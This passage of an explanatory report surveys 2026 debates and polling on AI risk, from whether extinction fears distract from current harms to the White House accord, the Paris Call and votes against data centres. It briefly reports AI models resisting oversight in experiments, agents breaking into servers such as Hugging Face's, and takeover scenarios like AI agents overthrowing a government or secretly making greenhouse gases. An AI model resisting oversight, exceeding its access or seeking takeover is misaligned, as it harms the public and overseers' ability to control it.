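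The only result that fits the distraction theory is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, half of the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so there could still be an effect limited to Britain.

Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi concluded that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But participants said existential harms would have about the same impact as immediate ones if they happened. People who had seriously imagined the end of humanity would surely have rated it worse than biased decisions, so many participants may have answered without much thought.

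Hoes and Gilardi's study does not disprove the distraction claim, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes it as proof that the claim "simply is not true". The study measured opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

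Concern about one risk doesn't always take resources from work on another, even when resources are limited. Suppose a regulator has 20 people working on fraud and discrimination by AI. If alarm about extinction leads it to move five of them to catastrophic risks, victims of fraud and discrimination lose a quarter of the staff protecting them. If the same alarm instead persuades the government to pay for another 20 people, and ten of them work on fraud, victims of fraud gain. Researchers would have to track budgets and staff over several years to find out which outcome is more common.

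The available evidence doesn't suggest that extinction has crowded out attention to AI's other harms. Allaham and colleagues found that few news articles about AI's harms mentioned existential risks, though their study ended well before the latest wave of warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also argues that talk of extinction probably didn't cause the rush of investment in AI. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made people more worried about extinction. It adds that such talk could still be a distraction when speakers discuss only hypothetical future systems and play down current harms.

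The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, worries that talk of AI leads people to neglect nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hoes and Gilardi's results can't show whether it does, because they concern immediate harms from AI.

### How quickly can AI change society?

Some researchers expect AI to be enormously important but think that both its builders and its fiercest critics misjudge how it will affect the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation, STABL. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will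 limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will.

Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug needs two years of discovery and ten years of testing and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 10.2. Even if discovery were instant, the total would still be ten years. Pinker's point about experiments leads to the same conclusion, since a machine can't shorten a trial by reasoning.

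Kapoor and colleagues ask whether such delays could be shortened while keeping testing safe. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. That criticism doesn't apply to patients who want to keep their doctor, or parents who want to keep teachers, if they value care from a person, because an AI's safety record wouldn't change their minds.

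They want many kinds of defence against catastrophic risk, and making AI systems behave as intended is only one of them. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is resilient whether a criminal, a software error or a rogue AI caused the failure. We can make such preparations without first settling what goals AI will have, and this is probably the most useful part of their argument.

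They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will speed up its own progress by automating AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where it has advanced fastest. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Christiano disagrees about how much time there is. He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to automate mathematics, and thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He thinks a group of them might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That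 may be so, but readers' motives are poor evidence of whether an essay is right, just as a company's motives are poor evidence of whether its warning is right.

A better objection to relying on slow institutions is that clinical trials, professional rules and cautious managers slow down people who want to use AI legally, but do much less to slow a criminal or an AI agent that breaks into a server. The OpenAI models, for example, didn't need Hugging Face to adopt them first. Kapoor and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect jobs, schools and hospitals to change more slowly than AI companies predict, but less reason to feel reassured about sabotage or loss of control.

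### Can a small chance justify great concern?

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Most people accept this in daily life when they insure their house against a fire that will probably never happen but don't insure an umbrella they will probably lose.

We can test the argument with a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. The systems estimate a less than 5% chance of a disaster on this scale by 2050. The table shows the average expected deaths per year for several probabilities, calculated by multiplying each probability by 830 million and dividing by the 24 years to the end of 2050.

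| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the AI forecasters' upper limit) | 41.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 2% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | 16.6 million | 690,000 |
| 0.88% (median superforecaster, same panel) | 7.3 million | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 830 | 35 |

Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and few people consider it hysterical to worry about road safety. The superforecasters' estimate, one of the lower ones, implies about a quarter as many expected deaths a year from AI. That figure would be ten times higher if the catastrophe killed everyone, even without counting the people who would have been born later. If the probability were one in a million, however, the danger would hardly matter next to ordinary causes of death. Whether the fear is justified therefore depends as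 much on the probability of the disaster as on its size.

The calculation isn't enough to decide what to do either. Suppose that delaying advanced AI for a year would cut the 5% risk by a tenth, to 4.5%. That would save about 4 million expected lives. If the delay also held up medical treatments that would have saved 5 million people, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. If it halved the risk instead, it would save about 21 million expected lives, far more than the 5 million lost. Under the precautionary principle, a company must show that its technology is harmless before selling it. Orben objects to this principle partly because people who apply it tend to forget the technology's benefits. Her objection also applies to anyone who counts only the deaths AI might cause.

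The case for caution is stronger because AI might do permanent damage. People can resume building AI after an unnecessary pause, but they can't recover from extinction. Delay also does permanent harm when patients die waiting for a treatment, though humanity would survive those deaths and could learn from the mistake.

Many philosophers distrust this kind of reasoning because it seems to prove too much. Anyone who reasons this way will give money to whoever tells the most extravagant story. Suppose a stranger says that humanity will die unless you give him $10, and you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is right. With 8.3 billion people alive, paying him saves about eight expected lives, which is an excellent return on $10. If he adds that trillions of future people also depend on it, the expected return is even higher.

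The concern about AI differs from the stranger's story in its evidence and its probability. Nothing supports his story, so paying him is just as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, and the two possibilities cancel out. The concern about AI has some support from experiments in which models resist oversight, from real break-ins and from the judgement of many people who know the technology. This evidence is disputed, but it wasn't invented to fit the stakes. A risk of 1% or 5% is also far larger than one in a billion, and governments routinely plan for floods that have a 1% chance of happening in a given year.

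It also helps to ask exactly how the disaster would happen. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, discussed in Breakthrough Journal, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, though hundreds of millions could die. But RAND found it plausible that AI could wipe out humanity by secretly producing huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. Breakthrough Journal reasonably objects that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret might also make more warheads. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI's safety. A nuclear war that leaves survivors is bad enough, and it is easier to explain how AI might help to start one.

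Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of the probability of doom is a good way to begin discussions of AI risk. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never seriously considered that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Similarly, a government that knew the probability of doom was exactly 5% still wouldn't know whether to protect laboratories, power grids or missile systems.

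### Did anyone agree to the risk?

An estimate of expected losses doesn't account for whether the people in danger accepted the risk. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 5% risk of death if the patient agrees, but may not operate on someone who has refused, however likely the operation is to help. Coxon's complaint about gambling with people's lives is also about consent. Most of the people AI might kill never agreed to the risk and may get little of the profit. Slovic's research suggests that people especially fear risks of this kind, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong to.

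This argument can also rule out too much. People drive down streets and build chemical plants without asking every neighbour for permission, and if everyone had a veto, almost nothing new would be possible. Refusing to build AI imposes risks without consent too, because a person with an incurable disease hasn't agreed to wait longer for a cure.

Societies usually solve this problem by letting elected governments decide which risks are acceptable. Governments set speed limits and inspect chemical plants, courts make companies compensate people who get hurt, and voters can change the rules if too many people die. After an extinction, nobody could be compensated or change the rules, so public agreement beforehand matters more for AI than for cars. The lack of consent is therefore a strong objection to a few companies deciding alone, but a weaker one to building AI with public approval and under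 public control.

It is harder to say whose approval would be enough. Several of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Even if every American voted to take the risk, the other 96% would share it without a vote.

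## What do worried people want done, and has policy responded?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and even more want them to meet independent safety standards. In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for outside audits but includes no commitment to slow down. Voters had more success against data centres. They opposed them in nearly every local ballot measure that November, mostly for reasons that had little to do with human survival.

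### How many people want AI to slow down?

From 24 to 27 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 American adults which of four options US AI companies should take. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same reason. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted companies to speed up, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, El Balad's Arabic report on the poll.

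*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed that month by the AP-NORC Center said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times.

Among people who gave an opinion, roughly 80% favoured slowing down in both the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls. Quinnipiac's overall figure was higher, at 77% for stopping or slowing compared with 55%, but nearly a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, compared with about 4% of Quinnipiac's. The gap probably reflects how easily each pollster let people say they didn't know.

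In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. This demand therefore predates the warnings of September 2026.

### Safety standards or a ban?

Most people would rather regulate advanced AI than ban it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for more caution, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked to choose between pairs of policies, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

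In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Aaron Scher, whose institute warns of extinction, says that nobody knows how to build such a system safely. If he is right, that condition would work as a ban for now, even though many people who support it reject a ban. But people tend to agree with statements put to them, so the forced-choice questions are the better guide to what voters want.

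Americans agree less about who should write AI safety rules than about whether to have them. Gallup found that 97% wanted rules, but 54% thought the government should create them and 53% thought companies should create them together. Independent testing by outside experts had more support, at 72%. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% thought the federal government should be able to block a risky one. Only 9% thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

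People who want AI regulated don't necessarily trust the government to do it. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. This may be why independent experts are so popular.

### Do people change their minds when a question mentions costs or China?

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of people supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Support was only slightly below the 91% who said guardrails were important when the question mentioned no trade-off.

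This is a weak test, because slowing AI down is no sacrifice for the 77% who already want that. A harder question would include a loss respondents would feel, such as giving up cheaper services or waiting two more years for a medical treatment.

Politicians constantly mention the risk of losing ground to China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how people rank it against safety. Polls that make people choose suggest that most put safety first. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In a Fox News poll that mentioned China, eight in ten voters still preferred a careful approach, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters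 say go slow on AI development*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even when told that America could lose its lead.

Words such as "careful" and "responsibly" favour one side of these questions, because hardly anyone wants to choose carelessness. The AP-NORC poll avoids this problem by having people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Mentioning China therefore doesn't seem to reverse people's preference for safety, though someone who sees only a question about China could easily conclude that Americans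 want an AI race.

Sponsors can also get the answers they want by choosing what to ask. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, found that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating it. The two results are compatible. Half of the institute's respondents wanted states to act until Congress passes federal rules, and someone with that view could also favour a single national policy. An industry lobbyist could use TechNet's result to argue for overriding state laws, which most voters don't want unless Congress passes federal rules to replace them.

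All these polls are American. Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI in daily life, so the demand for slowing down could be weaker elsewhere.

### Why doesn't this support put more pressure on politicians?

About seven in ten people told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But candidates also differ on prices, immigration and other issues, and few voters rank AI among their top priorities. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December 2025 but still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs.

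Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulation but didn't think the Democrats would do better. Politicians have little reason to take on a rich industry if they don't expect to gain votes by doing so.

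That industry is also spending heavily on politics. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other AI billionaires had put tens of millions of dollars into electing friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. People with billions at stake will follow a bill closely, while most of those who tell a pollster that they want safety standards will probably never find out how their representative voted.

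### The White House accord

On 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

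- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties, and it doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

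The administration has since set deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who should check for them.

The accord gives the public part of what they want. Outside auditing is close to the independent review that nearly nine in ten Americans support, but most people want the government to require it. In an AI Policy Institute poll, respondents preferred required safety review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The accord also does nothing about the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

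Public fear probably helped produce the accord. It says its steps will give the public confidence in the technology, which the White House had a reason to want five weeks before the midterm elections. The summer's break-ins seem to have shaped the text more directly, because the companies promise controls to stop their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. The companies also had their own motives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had been asking for government guardrails, while companies that dislike regulation may hope a voluntary promise will make a law seem unnecessary.

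Fear can lead to mild rules because opponents of strict rules want to act first. In March, Neil Chilson, a former Trump official who now works for a group that favours light regulation, urged Congress to adopt the president's proposals before "fear-based laws" stopped start-ups, according to The National (2026).

### The bills in Congress

Two bills discussed after Coxon's resignation match the policies that pollsters ask about. The FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties, would establish oversight of advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until safety rules are in place, according to The Next Web. If the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice poll question is a fair guide, voters would prefer an oversight law to a pause by about three to one.

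Neither had much chance of passing quickly. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and Trump supported fast development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's planned share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, but the company went public that autumn.

The events that alarmed the public, including the Hugging Face break-in, also alarmed politicians directly. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who promoted the FRONTIER Act that week, pointed to resigning researchers and models breaking out of their labs. Polls barely moved in September, so a sudden change in public opinion doesn't explain these proposals. Public opinion may matter more later, when members of Congress have to decide whether a vote for regulation is politically safe.

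### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have responded with declarations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each signatory decide when testing applies. The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

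Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal addresses everyone who would share the risk, including people in countries without a leading AI company, but he can't compel any government to take part.

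The link to public fear is weaker here than in Washington. A majority of French people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so President Macron had a receptive public for the Paris Call. But shared incident alerts are just as useful against ordinary cyberattacks, which governments would want to prevent even if nobody feared extinction.

### What were voters against when they voted against data centres?

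On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents there and elsewhere talked about utility bills, water and air pollution.

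Polls from before the vote show similar concerns. Reuters (2026) reported that 77% of Americans in June worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with little difference between the parties. In early September, 61% of 1,503 likely voters opposed building data centres in a *New York Times* and Siena University poll. The biggest worry was water or the environment for 32% and the effect on local communities and resources for 21%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Another 18% mentioned a general distrust or dislike of AI. People who fear extinction can only be part of that 18%, which also includes people tired of chatbots or worried about their jobs.

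Still, electricity bills can't fully explain the opposition to data centres. Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about bills in June, yet in Quinnipiac's September poll 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Democrats care more about environmental harm from AI, and some may dislike the building boom because Trump promotes it. Overall opposition also rose from 65% to 72% between March and September, more than the margins of error would explain. The warnings about AI may have contributed, but so may six more months of local disputes and rising electricity prices.

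One experiment suggests that some opponents of data centres care about rules for AI itself. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing it without AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards for safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. Those safeguards would not necessarily reduce water or electricity use, so the 19-point drop is hard to explain if everyone was thinking only about their bills. Some people may, however, have found the word "safeguards" reassuring.

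Opponents of data centres also have an advantage over people who fear superintelligence, because a data centre needs a site and local officials often have the power to refuse it. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, has said that towns have a right under planning and zoning to call a project inappropriate, according to WSHU. A company that trains a dangerous model doesn't need permission from the people it might harm. Neighbours of a data centre can also see the building and hear the cooling fans, and they know which council meeting to attend.

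Someone who fears extinction could still sensibly vote against a data centre, since AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power. But a developer that one town rejects can apply to another. In June the United States had 1,062 planned projects, so the 40 measures that the industry lost would have stopped about 4% of them if each had stopped one. Some measures may stop more than one, but local restrictions on construction don't require safety tests for the models running in the 710 data centres already operating.
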